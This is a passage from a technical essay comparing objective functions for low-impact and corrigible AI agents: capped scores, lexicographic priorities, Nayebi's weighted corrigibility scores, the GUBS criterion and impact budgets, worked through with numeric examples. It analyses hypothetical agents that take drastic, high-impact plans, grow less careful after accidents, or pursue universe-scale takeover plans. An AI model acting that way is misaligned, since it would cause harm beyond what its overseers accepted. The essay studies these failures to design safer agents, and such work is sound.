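with p = 0.95, and can mix plans. The constrained optimum is the mixture that takes Thorough with probability 5/8 and Light otherwise. Here are the scores at two weights:

| Policy | min(s, 0.95) | I | Score at ε = 0.03 | Score at ε = 0.01 |
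|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.90 | 1 | 0.870 | 0.890 |
| Mixture | 0.95 | 3.5 | 0.845 | 0.915 |
| Medium | 0.95 | 4.5 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Thorough | 0.95 | 5 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| Drastic | 0.95 | 100 | −2.050 | −0.050 |

At ε = 0.03 the agent takes Light, and at ε = 0.01 it takes the mixture. It switches at ε = 0.02, which is 1/λ for the multiplier λ = 50. Moving from Light toward Thorough adds 50 units of impact per unit of success probability, and below the cap the agent accepts up to 1/ε units of impact for the same gain. If ε is less than 0.02, it raises s to 0.95 and stops there, because more success adds nothing to its score. Every ε below 0.02 therefore gives exactly the constrained optimum, which no weight achieves with the uncapped score.

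Since min(s, p) = p − max(0, p − s), maximizing this score is the same as minimizing

I + (1/ε) × max(0, p − s).

This is the one-sided penalty that selected Medium earlier, when the agent could not randomize. The cut-off there is 1/70, or about 0.014, instead of 0.02. Optimization researchers call such a penalty *exact* because above some finite size it gives the solution of the constrained problem itself, not an approximation.

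Some penalties on a shortfall are not exact. If the agent instead minimizes I + c × (p − s)² when it falls short, the penalty for the last small part of the shortfall is negligible. On the frontier between Light and Thorough, the agent stops at a shortfall of 25/c. With c = 10,000, it succeeds with probability 0.9475, and no finite c raises that probability to 0.95.

Like the other goals that apply a cap after averaging, the capped score is not an expected utility. At ε = 0.01, the mixture of Light and Thorough scores 0.915, more than either plan alone.

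A fixed ε also limits how much impact the agent will accept to reach a demanding threshold. If p is 0.985, the agent has to mix Thorough with Drastic to reach it, which adds 5,000 units of impact per unit of success probability. An agent with ε = 0.01 will accept at most 100, so it takes Thorough and falls short by half a percentage point. This satisfies the fourth aim but violates the second, which forbids giving up success probability below p to reduce impact. Only an agent with ε below 0.0002 would mix in Drastic to reach 0.985. If no plan can reach the threshold, the cap has no effect, and lowering ε leads to Drastic as before.

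### When a finite weight is enough

The capped and uncapped scores are both examples of a general method. A planner who wants to minimize one quantity and then, among the solutions, a second quantity can instead minimize the first plus a small multiple δ of the second. In *Exact Regularization of Convex Programs*, Friedlander and Tseng (2006) prove that for convex problems, some positive δ gives exactly the same solutions if and only if the second minimization has a Lagrange multiplier. If μ is such a multiplier, every δ below 1/μ works.

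For the low-impact agent, the first quantity is the shortfall in success and the second is impact. The problem is convex if the agent can randomize. Without a cap, the second stage minimizes impact among policies with the highest attainable success probability, 0.999. The smallest multiplier for that constraint is 5,000, so the cut-off is 0.0002. Capping success at 0.95 lowers the smallest multiplier to 50 and raises the cut-off to 0.02. A moderate weight is then enough because the cap moves the second stage from the steep end of the frontier to a flatter part.

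The theorem also explains why the agent always cuts a little impact from the most careful plan. As success becomes nearly certain, the impact the agent must add per unit of success probability grows without limit, so no finite multiplier exists. Friedlander and Tseng construct a convex problem with three variables whose solutions likewise approach the correct one as δ shrinks but never equal it. They also show that if the first quantity grows at least as fast as the square of the distance from its set of solutions, the error is at most proportional to δ, which matches t = ε/2.

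Linear problems always have a multiplier, and Sherali and Soyster showed in *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (1983) that a finite weight is always enough for them. This result covers both the agent that mixes finitely many plans and the earlier linear program for a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions.

A designer may know that a suitable weight exists without knowing its value. Friedlander and Tseng tested their result on six randomly generated linear programs, each with 1,000 variables and 100 constraints. The secondary goal was to minimize the sum of the variables' absolute values, which tends to produce solutions with few nonzero entries. The cut-offs for the weight ranged from 0.00015 to 0.21, a factor of about 1,400 between problems of the same size. They found each cut-off by solving the first stage, then the second, and taking the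 multiplier from the second. Solving both stages already gives the designer the lexicographic solution, so the weight is no longer needed.

### Infinitesimal weights

A weight that is positive but smaller than every positive real number would be below every cut-off. Cococcioni, Pappalardo and Sergeyev build an algorithm on this idea in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Linear Programming using Grossone Methodology*. They use a number system with an infinite unit called *grossone*, written here as G. Its reciprocal 1/G is infinitely small, and 1/G² is infinitely small even compared with 1/G. They multiply the most important objective by 1, the next by 1/G, the third by 1/G², and so on, then add the results.

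With success first and impact second, Thorough scores 0.98 − 5/G, Drastic 0.999 − 100/G and Extreme 0.9991 − 1,000,000/G. Extreme scores highest because its first term is 0.0001 larger than Drastic's, and any finite multiple of 1/G is smaller than that. Cococcioni and colleagues prove that for linear problems with a bounded set of options, the single objective with infinitesimal weights has the same solutions as the lexicographic problem. They adapt the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs, to calculate with infinitesimal numbers.

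The approach has two alternatives. A planner can search for a finite weight, which they say may take longer than solving the lexicographic problem directly. Or the planner can optimize success first and then impact, using the earlier procedure for rankings with slack, with the slack set to zero. This second alternative takes only two ordinary linear programs, so the approach offers only a modest saving over it.

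For the designer of a low-impact agent, an infinitesimal weight on impact is mainly a compact way to write strict priority, much like Hausner's lists of utilities. It leads to the same drastic choices and does not restore continuity. It also doesn't help when no plan is best. On the frontier s = 1 − exp(−I), for example, doubling a plan's impact always raises its success probability by a real amount, which outweighs any finite impact multiplied by the infinitesimal weight 1/G. Applied to the capped score, an infinitesimal weight gives the capped lexicographic goal in every problem.

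### Learning strict priorities

An agent that learns from experience can only estimate its chance of success. Two equally good plans will almost never have exactly equal estimates, so an agent that considers impact only to break ties may never consider it. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents two families of algorithms that handle this with a small tolerance τ.

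Value-based algorithms estimate each action's value separately for each reward. In every state, the agent keeps the actions whose estimated value for the first reward is within τ of the best, then filters the remaining actions by the second reward in the same way, and so on. Skalse and colleagues prove that for finite problems, under standard conditions on training, the agent ends up with a lexicographically best policy if τ is smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions. Taken literally, this condition excludes exact ties, which are the only cases where the second reward matters, so they presumably mean the smallest nonzero difference.

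This is the minimum difference d again, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a designer generally can't know it in advance. They therefore also prove a weaker guarantee for any τ, which is that the eventual loss on the first reward is at most

τ/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. With τ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the loss could be as much as 0.1. If the first reward were 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise, this would be a tenth of the whole scale.

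The policy-based family adjusts the policy directly and uses Lagrange multipliers. The agent optimizes the first reward, then the second subject to losing at most τ on the first, and τ shrinks to zero during training. The method needs this tolerance because Slater's condition requires that some policy satisfy the constraint with a margin, and without the tolerance none would. The agent can optimize all the rewards at once because it learns the less important ones more slowly. At each step it follows a weighted sum of the rewards, and the weight on the second reward relative to the first falls to zero during training. The method therefore uses vanishing weights, but the algorithm lowers them gradually and nobody has to choose a final value.

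Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with three methods for constrained reinforcement learning in three simulated environments. Their algorithms had to minimize a safety cost first and maximize a reward second. The other methods tried either to maximize reward within a limit on the cost or on the probability of a high cost, or to keep both cost and reward within given bounds.

In the first environment, the agent balances a pole on a cart and incurs a cost when the cart leaves a safe region. The lexicographic algorithms and two of the three competitors learned fairly safe policies. Among these, the value-based algorithm earned the most reward, about as much as standard algorithms that ignored the cost. The two policy-based algorithms reduced the cost more aggressively but earned less reward.

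The second environment is a large grid with unsafe squares, where the agent moves in a random direction a tenth of the time. The policy-based algorithms earned the most reward and were about as safe as two competitors. The value-based algorithm was the safest but earned no reward. It may have been following its priorities, because an agent that puts safety strictly first should not head for the goal if every route there adds some risk.

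In the third, a car has to cross a busy intersection, and no algorithm learned to collide less often than an agent acting at random, though they did get better at reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, since the lexicographic algorithms moved on to the second objective when the first was too difficult. Whether this is desirable depends on the order of the objectives. A low-impact agent that could not learn its task would turn to reducing its impact, which would probably be harmless. In the experiment, avoiding collisions came first, and the agent that could not learn to do so still drove into traffic to reach its destination.

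Skalse and colleagues argue that lexicographic learning suits a designer who wants a policy to be as safe as possible but doesn't know how safe it can be. The same approach has a drawback when the task comes first, because the agent pursues the highest attainable chance of success, however large the impact. Their algorithms have no threshold beyond which further gains in the first reward no longer matter.

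Tercan and Prabhu use such thresholds in their policy-based method. At each step, the agent finds the most important objective still below its threshold and looks for a policy change that improves that objective without making the more important ones worse. To do this, the algorithm projects the objective's direction of steepest improvement onto a cone around the corresponding direction for each more important objective. A narrower cone gives those objectives more protection. They report that the method works on problems where thresholded Q-learning fails.

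### Large gaps between weights

A designer can also choose fixed weights far enough apart to guarantee the priorities in advance. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies this approach to *corrigibility*, which means remaining open to correction and shutdown by humans. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five scores, which reward, in order of importance, deferring to humans, keeping its off switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task.

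This order reverses the one in "do the task well enough, then minimize impact", because Nayebi's agent pursues its task only as far as the other four scores allow. Its impact score is based on *attainable utility preservation*, which penalizes an action for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved.

Nayebi describes the scores as combined lexicographically, but the weights are ordinary real numbers. The priorities hold because of assumptions about the size of the scores. Let α₄ be the weight on low impact and α₅ the weight on the task. The task score always lies between −B and B, so an agent that causes some impact can gain at most 2Bα₅ on the task. If doing so always lowers the impact score by at least c, it loses at least cα₄. Low impact therefore takes priority if

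α₄ > (2B/c)α₅.

This is the earlier rule for a bounded quantity and a minimum difference, with task and impact swapped. If B = 1, low impact needs more than 200 times the weight of the task when c = 0.01, and more than 20,000 times when c = 0.0001. If actions can have arbitrarily small impacts, there is no minimum c and no finite weight is enough. An agent would then accept small impacts whenever the task made them worthwhile, which may be tolerable unless they accumulate.

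Large gaps also make the agent sensitive to errors. Nayebi proves that for a single step, the probability of a safety failure is at most proportional to the errors in the learned scores and in the agent's planning. For example, when B = 1 and c = 0.01, the weights 800, 600, 500, 400 and 1 satisfy all of the required gaps. With these weights, the learned total can vary by about 3,600, but the theorem guarantees a failure probability of at most 1% only if that total is accurate to within about 0.005, even if the planning is perfect. The agent might be safe with larger errors, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

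Over many steps, the agent might accept a penalty now for the sake of its later scores, so the gaps have to outweigh the future as well. Nayebi's theorem for this case assumes that the safety margins, which measure how much the agent loses by violating a priority in one step, are all greater than

2Tγ/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and T is the sum of the first four weights plus Bα₅. This assumption is much stronger than it looks. The margin for low impact is at most α₄, and T is more than 4α₄, because the other three safety weights are all larger than α₄. The assumption therefore requires

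α₄ > 8α₄γ/(1 − γ),

which is possible only if γ is below 1/9. Such an agent gives the next step less than a ninth of the weight it gives the current one, whereas reinforcement learning researchers usually use discount factors above 0.9.

Nayebi acknowledges that the proofs rely on fixed gaps and suggests enlarging the gaps automatically as γ approaches 1. But enlarging the gaps cannot satisfy this assumption, because the weights that increase the margins also increase T. A guarantee for far-sighted agents would need a different bound on what the agent can gain later by violating a priority now.

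## Which real-valued utilities come closest, and what do they give up?

Two kinds of utility function come closest to the constrained goal. One gives success a fixed weight, as in λs − I, and limits the impact an agent will accept but not how far its chance of success may fall. The other combines a bounded penalty on impact with a constant reward for finishing the task, and keeps the agent close to the best attainable chance of success but doesn't limit its impact. No agent can respect both limits in every problem.

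### A fixed weight against a fixed threshold

On the earlier frontier s = 1 − exp(−kI), where k is larger for easier tasks, compare an agent that maximizes 20s − I with one that minimizes I subject to s ≥ 0.95. The fixed-weight agent keeps adding impact until one more unit would raise s by only 1/20. It therefore stops at

s = 1 − 1/(20k),

and does nothing if k is 0.05 or less. The threshold agent always needs an impact of ln(20)/k.

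| k | s with λ = 20 | I with λ = 20 | s with p = 0.95 | I with p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 3 | 0.95 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.95 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 300 |

The agents agree at k = 1, where the multiplier for p = 0.95 happens to be 20. On the easiest task, the fixed-weight agent exceeds the 0.95 chance of success the designer asked for. On harder tasks it falls short of 0.95, and it doesn't attempt the hardest. The threshold agent reaches 0.95 every time, but its impact grows without limit as k shrinks.

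The fixed-weight agent's impact can't grow like this. Suppose it can do nothing at no impact, and let s₀ be the probability that the task gets done anyway. It chooses another policy only if λs − I is at least λs₀, so

I ≤ λ(s − s₀) ≤ λ.

The proof works for any set of policies. With λ = 20, the agent never accepts an expected impact above 20, and on this frontier its impact peaks at about 7.4, when k is about 0.14. It therefore satisfies the fourth aim, not accepting a huge impact for a tiny gain in success. It fails the second aim because it gives up success for lower impact even when its probability of success is below p. The threshold agent satisfies the second aim but fails the fourth.

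The ceiling applies only to average impact, so a 0.1% chance of an impact of 15,000 is acceptable at λ = 20. If the agent decides on each task separately, the ceiling applies to each task, and a hundred tasks could have a total average impact of 2,000. The ceiling is λ only if doing nothing has no impact. If doing nothing has an impact of I₀, the ceiling rises to λ + I₀, which matters once an agent has started work that it can't safely abandon.

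Planning researchers faced a similar choice for problems in which every policy might fail. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, proposed one model in which failure carries a finite penalty and another in which the penalty is infinite. They illustrate the finite penalty with a fan who remembers on the day of a concert that it is in another city. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time, while a regular airline is much cheaper but involves a connection that the fan might miss. Missing the concert wastes only the ticket, so they think a rational fan would take the airline. They illustrate the infinite penalty with an expedition to Mount Everest, where failure means death. In that case, they maximize the probability of success first and minimize cost second.

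Failing to fill the cauldron is more like missing a concert than dying on Everest, which is a reason to prefer a fixed weight. But the owner must then specify how much impact would be as bad as failure, which a threshold doesn't require.

The finite price is the earlier penalty D for quitting. Kolobov and colleagues rejected a simpler version in which the agent paid D only when it reached a dead end, a state from which success is impossible. Suppose an action costs ε(D + 1) and succeeds with probability ε, but otherwise leads to a dead end. Its expected cost is

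ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε,

so a state where this was the only action would count as worse than a dead end, even though success was still possible. The option to quit keeps the expected remaining cost at or below D, just as the option to do nothing keeps the low-impact agent's expected impact at or below λ.

### A bounded penalty and a constant reward

The fixed-weight agent can give up any amount of success because its penalty for impact has no upper limit. Freire and Delgado remove this possibility with the model they call GUBS, short for Goals with Utility-Based Semantics. It gives each run of a policy the utility

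u(C) + K if the run reaches the goal, and u(C) if it doesn't.

Here C is the run's total cost, which for a low-impact agent is its impact. K is a constant, and u is a bounded function that decreases as C rises. The agent maximizes the expected value of this utility, so it satisfies all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

Let w be the difference between the maximum and minimum of u. If K is greater than w, the agent prefers every run that reaches the goal to every run that doesn't. A successful run gets at least the minimum of u plus K, which is more than the maximum of u, and a failed run gets at most that maximum. Between two successful runs, the agent prefers the one with the higher u.

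Freire and Delgado then prove a result about probabilities. Suppose policy A succeeds with probability P and policy B with a lower probability P′. Setting the minimum of u to zero for simplicity, A is worth at least KP, even if its costs are enormous. B is worth at most P′(K + w), which it would reach if its successful runs cost nothing. The agent can therefore prefer B only if

P′/P > K/(K + w).

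The condition no longer depends on the costs, so the same K works in every problem. In their example, one policy succeeds with probability 0.90 at a cost of 1,000 and another with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. With w = 1, any K above 89 guarantees that the agent takes the more reliable policy, because K/(K + 1) is then greater than 0.89/0.90. This would hold even if the more reliable policy cost 1,000,000. If K = w and some policy is certain to succeed, the agent's choice succeeds at least half the time.

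The proof assumes that every failed run has an infinite cost. This suits a stranded robot that keeps paying for each step, but a low-impact agent can fail without any impact by doing nothing. A failed run can then have the highest value of u, so B may be worth as much as w + KP′. The agent can now prefer B only if

P − P′ < w/K.

The guarantee now lets the success probability fall short of the best attainable by up to w/K, instead of by a fraction of the best. In the example, K must be at least 100 instead of 89. A designer who wants the agent to stay within 0.05 of the best attainable success probability needs K = 20w. If even the best policy succeeds less than 5% of the time, an agent with that K may do nothing. With K = w, the allowed shortfall is 1, so nothing is guaranteed.

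Freire and Delgado tested the model on their river problem, using u(C) = exp(−0.1C), so w = 1. The river is 5 squares wide and 100 long. The agent starts on the bank one square from the waterfall's row. When the agent swims, the current overrides its chosen move and carries it downstream with probability 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, depending on the version of the problem.

With K = 1, the theorem guarantees a success probability of only 0.5, but the agent succeeded more than 96% of the time in all three versions. With larger K, up to 30, it took the bridge only in the strongest current; in the weaker currents it kept swimming and still succeeded almost every time. Under strict priority, it would take the bridge in all three versions.

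### The same guarantee in every problem

Crispino, Silva and Delgado (2023), in *GUBS criterion*, named this kind of guarantee *α-strong probability-to-goal priority*. A decision rule has it if, in every problem, whenever the rule ranks one policy at least as high as another, the first policy's probability of success is at least α times the second's. A designer can therefore choose α without knowing which problems the agent will face.

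Strict priority has the property for α = 1. Crispino (2023), in *Compromissos arbitrários entre custo e probabilidade à meta e algoritmo de busca*, a master's thesis, proves that a finite penalty for giving up has it only for α = 0, which guarantees nothing. Whatever the penalty, there is a problem in which reaching the goal costs at least as much as quitting. The same is true of a fixed weight, which is why the agent with λ = 20 did nothing at k = 0.01. GUBS has the property for any α below 1 if

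K ≥ wα/(1 − α).

For α = 0.95 this requires K = 19w. As in the original theorem, failed runs must have infinite cost.

*Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado) describes a traveler who is at home at 11 a.m. and must reach the airport by 11 p.m. Leaving at once succeeds with probability 0.999, and leaving in two hours succeeds with probability 0.998. Under strict priority, the traveler leaves at once. GUBS with α = 0.998, which requires K = 499w, rules out staying at home but does not determine which departure time is better.

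The only other rule known to have the property for every α is *α-MCMP*, which made an agent in an earlier example give up at random on a task it could complete with certainty. In that example, a GUBS agent with K = 20 and the river problem's utility chooses the plan that always succeeds, worth about 20, over the slightly lower-cost plan that succeeds 95% of the time, worth about 19.

### What the bounded penalty gives up

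The function u has a limited range, so it gives nearly the same value to all impacts beyond some point. The following table applies u(I) = exp(−0.1I) and K = 20 to the five plans, assuming that each plan always has exactly its listed impact. The last column gives the scores when the agent has caused 5 units of impact before it chooses.

| Plan | s | I | Score | Score after an earlier impact of 5 |
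|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.607 |
| Light | 0.90 | 1 | 18.905 | 18.549 |
| Medium | 0.96 | 4.5 | 19.838 | 19.587 |
| Thorough | 0.98 | 5 | 20.207 | 19.968 |
| Drastic | 0.999 | 100 | 19.980 | 19.980 |

The agent sensibly chooses Thorough. But if Thorough were unavailable, it would prefer Drastic to Medium. It would also prefer Extreme, the earlier plan with a success probability of 0.9991 and an impact of a million, to Drastic. Raising the impact from 100 to a million lowers u by only 0.00005, while the extra 0.0001 of success probability raises it by 0.002.

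In an example from Crispino, one plan is certain to succeed and has a cost of 1,000,001, while the other has a cost of 1 but fails one time in a million. With u(C) = exp(−0.4C), the agent takes the risky plan unless K is above about 670,000. This choice is more reasonable than that of strict priority, which always takes the certain plan. However, the cut-off would be practically the same if the certain plan had a cost of 100 or a billion.

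If effort can vary continuously, the agent may never find a stopping point. On the frontier with k = 0.1, and again with u(I) = exp(−0.1I) and K = 20, its score is

20 − 19 exp(−0.1I),

which keeps rising as I grows. The threshold agent stops at an impact of 30 on this frontier, and the agent with λ = 20 stops at 6.9. A function u that levels off more slowly would make the GUBS agent stop here, but it would fail in the same way on a frontier that approaches certainty more slowly still.

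A bounded penalty also makes some gambles with impact attractive. With u(I) = exp(−0.1I), the agent prefers an even chance of no impact or an impact of a million (average u of 0.5) to a certain impact of 7 (u of 0.497). This may explain why, in the strongest current of the river experiment, GUBS achieved a lower probability of success for the same cost than a penalty for quitting or a discount factor did. Freire and Delgado blamed risk aversion, but an exponential penalty of this kind favors risk, as they acknowledge in a later paper with a third author. The gap shrank when they made u fall more slowly, which makes u closer to a straight line over the relevant costs.

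That later paper, by Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, examines another consequence, which is that the best action depends on the cost the agent has already incurred. If the agent has caused an impact of C and causes c more, then

exp(−0.1(C + c)) = exp(−0.1C) × exp(−0.1c).

Past impact therefore shrinks the penalty for future impact, while the reward for success stays the same. In the table, an earlier impact of 5 is enough to move the agent from Thorough to Drastic. Freire and colleagues prove that, once the accumulated cost passes some finite level, an agent with an exponential u maximizes its probability of success and considers cost only to break ties. A low-impact agent with this utility would become less careful after every accident. The fixed-weight agent doesn't have this problem, because past impact lowers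 the score of all its options equally.

The dependence on past cost also makes planning harder, because the agent has to know its running total and its current state. When costs are whole numbers, the exact algorithm of Freire and colleagues calculates an action for every combination of state and running total, up to the total where strict priority takes over, which can take a lot of memory. Crispino and colleagues developed an approximate method that plans one action at a time by simulating possible futures.

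No utility can guarantee both a fixed fraction of the best attainable success probability and a ceiling on impact. Suppose an agent can either do nothing, which is certain to fail, or carry out a plan that is certain to succeed and has an impact of M. The first guarantee requires the agent to carry out the plan however large M is, while the second requires it to do nothing once M exceeds the ceiling. The same conflict applies to rankings and constraints, so a designer has to decide which guarantee matters more.

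### Capping impact and maximizing success

A designer who cares more about capping impact can do so directly, by telling the agent to maximize s while keeping I at or below a fixed limit. On the frontier s = 1 − exp(−kI), a limit of 3 gives about the same result at k = 1 as the weight of 20 and the threshold of 0.95. At k = 0.1 the agent succeeds only 26% of the time, and at k = 0.01 only 3%. At k = 10 it uses all 3 units of impact, ten times what a 95% chance of success requires, to reduce its risk of failure to about one in ten trillion. The limit prevents large impacts but gives the agent no reason to stay below it, so the agent fails the first and third aims.

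Like the chance constraint, a limit on expected impact violates independence. But expected utility can represent a related goal that scores a run 1 if it finishes the task within the impact budget and 0 otherwise. Freire and Delgado mention research on this kind of goal, in which the agent can take risks while it has used little of the budget but should avoid them as it nears the limit. Once the agent exceeds the budget, it scores 0 whatever it does next, so the goal no longer restrains it.

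The AI safety researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, compared a budget with a weight. In the post, an AI called Frank has to fetch the pinkest object it can find, and an object's distance stands for the impact of fetching it. Frank can take the best object within a radius R, or maximize

u − I/R,

where u is the object's pinkness. Multiplying this score by R gives Ru − I, so if u is the probability of success, R is the weight λ. In both versions, Frank does nothing when R is small enough and ignores impact when R is large enough.

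TurnTrout proves that any plan chosen at some weight is also chosen at some budget, but the reverse is not always true. Among the five plans, as the budget rises, the agent switches to Light at 1, Medium at 4.5, Thorough at 5 and Drastic at 100, but no weight makes it choose Medium.

The post favors weights partly because they tend to postpone catastrophic plans. If Drastic counts as a catastrophe and any success probability from 0.95 to 0.98 is satisfactory, the agent first takes Drastic at about 22 times the budget at which it first takes a satisfactory plan. With weights, the ratio is 100, because the agent first takes Thorough at a weight of 50 and Drastic at 5,000.

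A large ratio makes it safer to start with a small R and raise it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein worried that operators using this method might skip the useful range in a single step. TurnTrout gives a condition that prevents this. Suppose u lies between 0 and 1, every catastrophe has an impact of at least I_c, and no satisfactory plan that could be optimal has an impact above I_s. Let a and b be the lowest and highest satisfactory scores. Then

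- a satisfactory plan becomes optimal by R = I_s/(b − a) at the latest, provided no catastrophe does first
- no catastrophe becomes optimal before R = (I_c − I_s)/(1 − a).

If the second value is much larger than the first, there is a wide *buffer* between them. For example, if satisfactory plans score between 0.4 and 0.7 and catastrophes have at least 10 times their impact, the second value is at least 4.5 times the first. In that case, operators who start with a low enough R and never more than quadruple it in one step can't skip the useful range.

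For the five plans, with a = 0.95, b = 0.98, I_s = 5 and I_c = 100, the two values are about 167 and 1,900. The guaranteed ratio is therefore about 11, well below the true ratio of 100 but still useful. The operators can apply the condition without a complete list of plans, but they need reliable bounds on impact and a safe starting point. TurnTrout warns that even R = 1 could be too high in some units, and suggests starting with the impact of making one paperclip.

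In a comment on the post, Donald Hobson imagines a plan with an impact of 10^50 and a utility of 10^1000, which probably involves taking over the universe. An agent that weighs impact against utility would approve it, so Hobson concludes that "a constraint is better than a scaling factor". TurnTrout replies that utility in the post can't exceed 1, and that the buffer condition makes the weight safe. The reply is correct for a low-impact agent whose score is a success probability, because its expected impact can't exceed λ. The objection would apply to an agent whose utility grew without limit with the number of paperclips.

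A budget still limits impact more tightly than a weight does. To choose Thorough over Light, an agent needs a weight above 50, although Thorough has an impact of only 5. With a weight of 51, it would also accept an impact of 45 in another problem if that were the only way to succeed, which a budget of 5 would rule out. A designer could use both, for example by maximizing 60s − I with expected impact limited to 10. The agent would still choose Thorough from the table, and on the easy task with k = 10 it would stop at an impact of about 0.6 instead of using up its budget. However, the limit would again violate independence.
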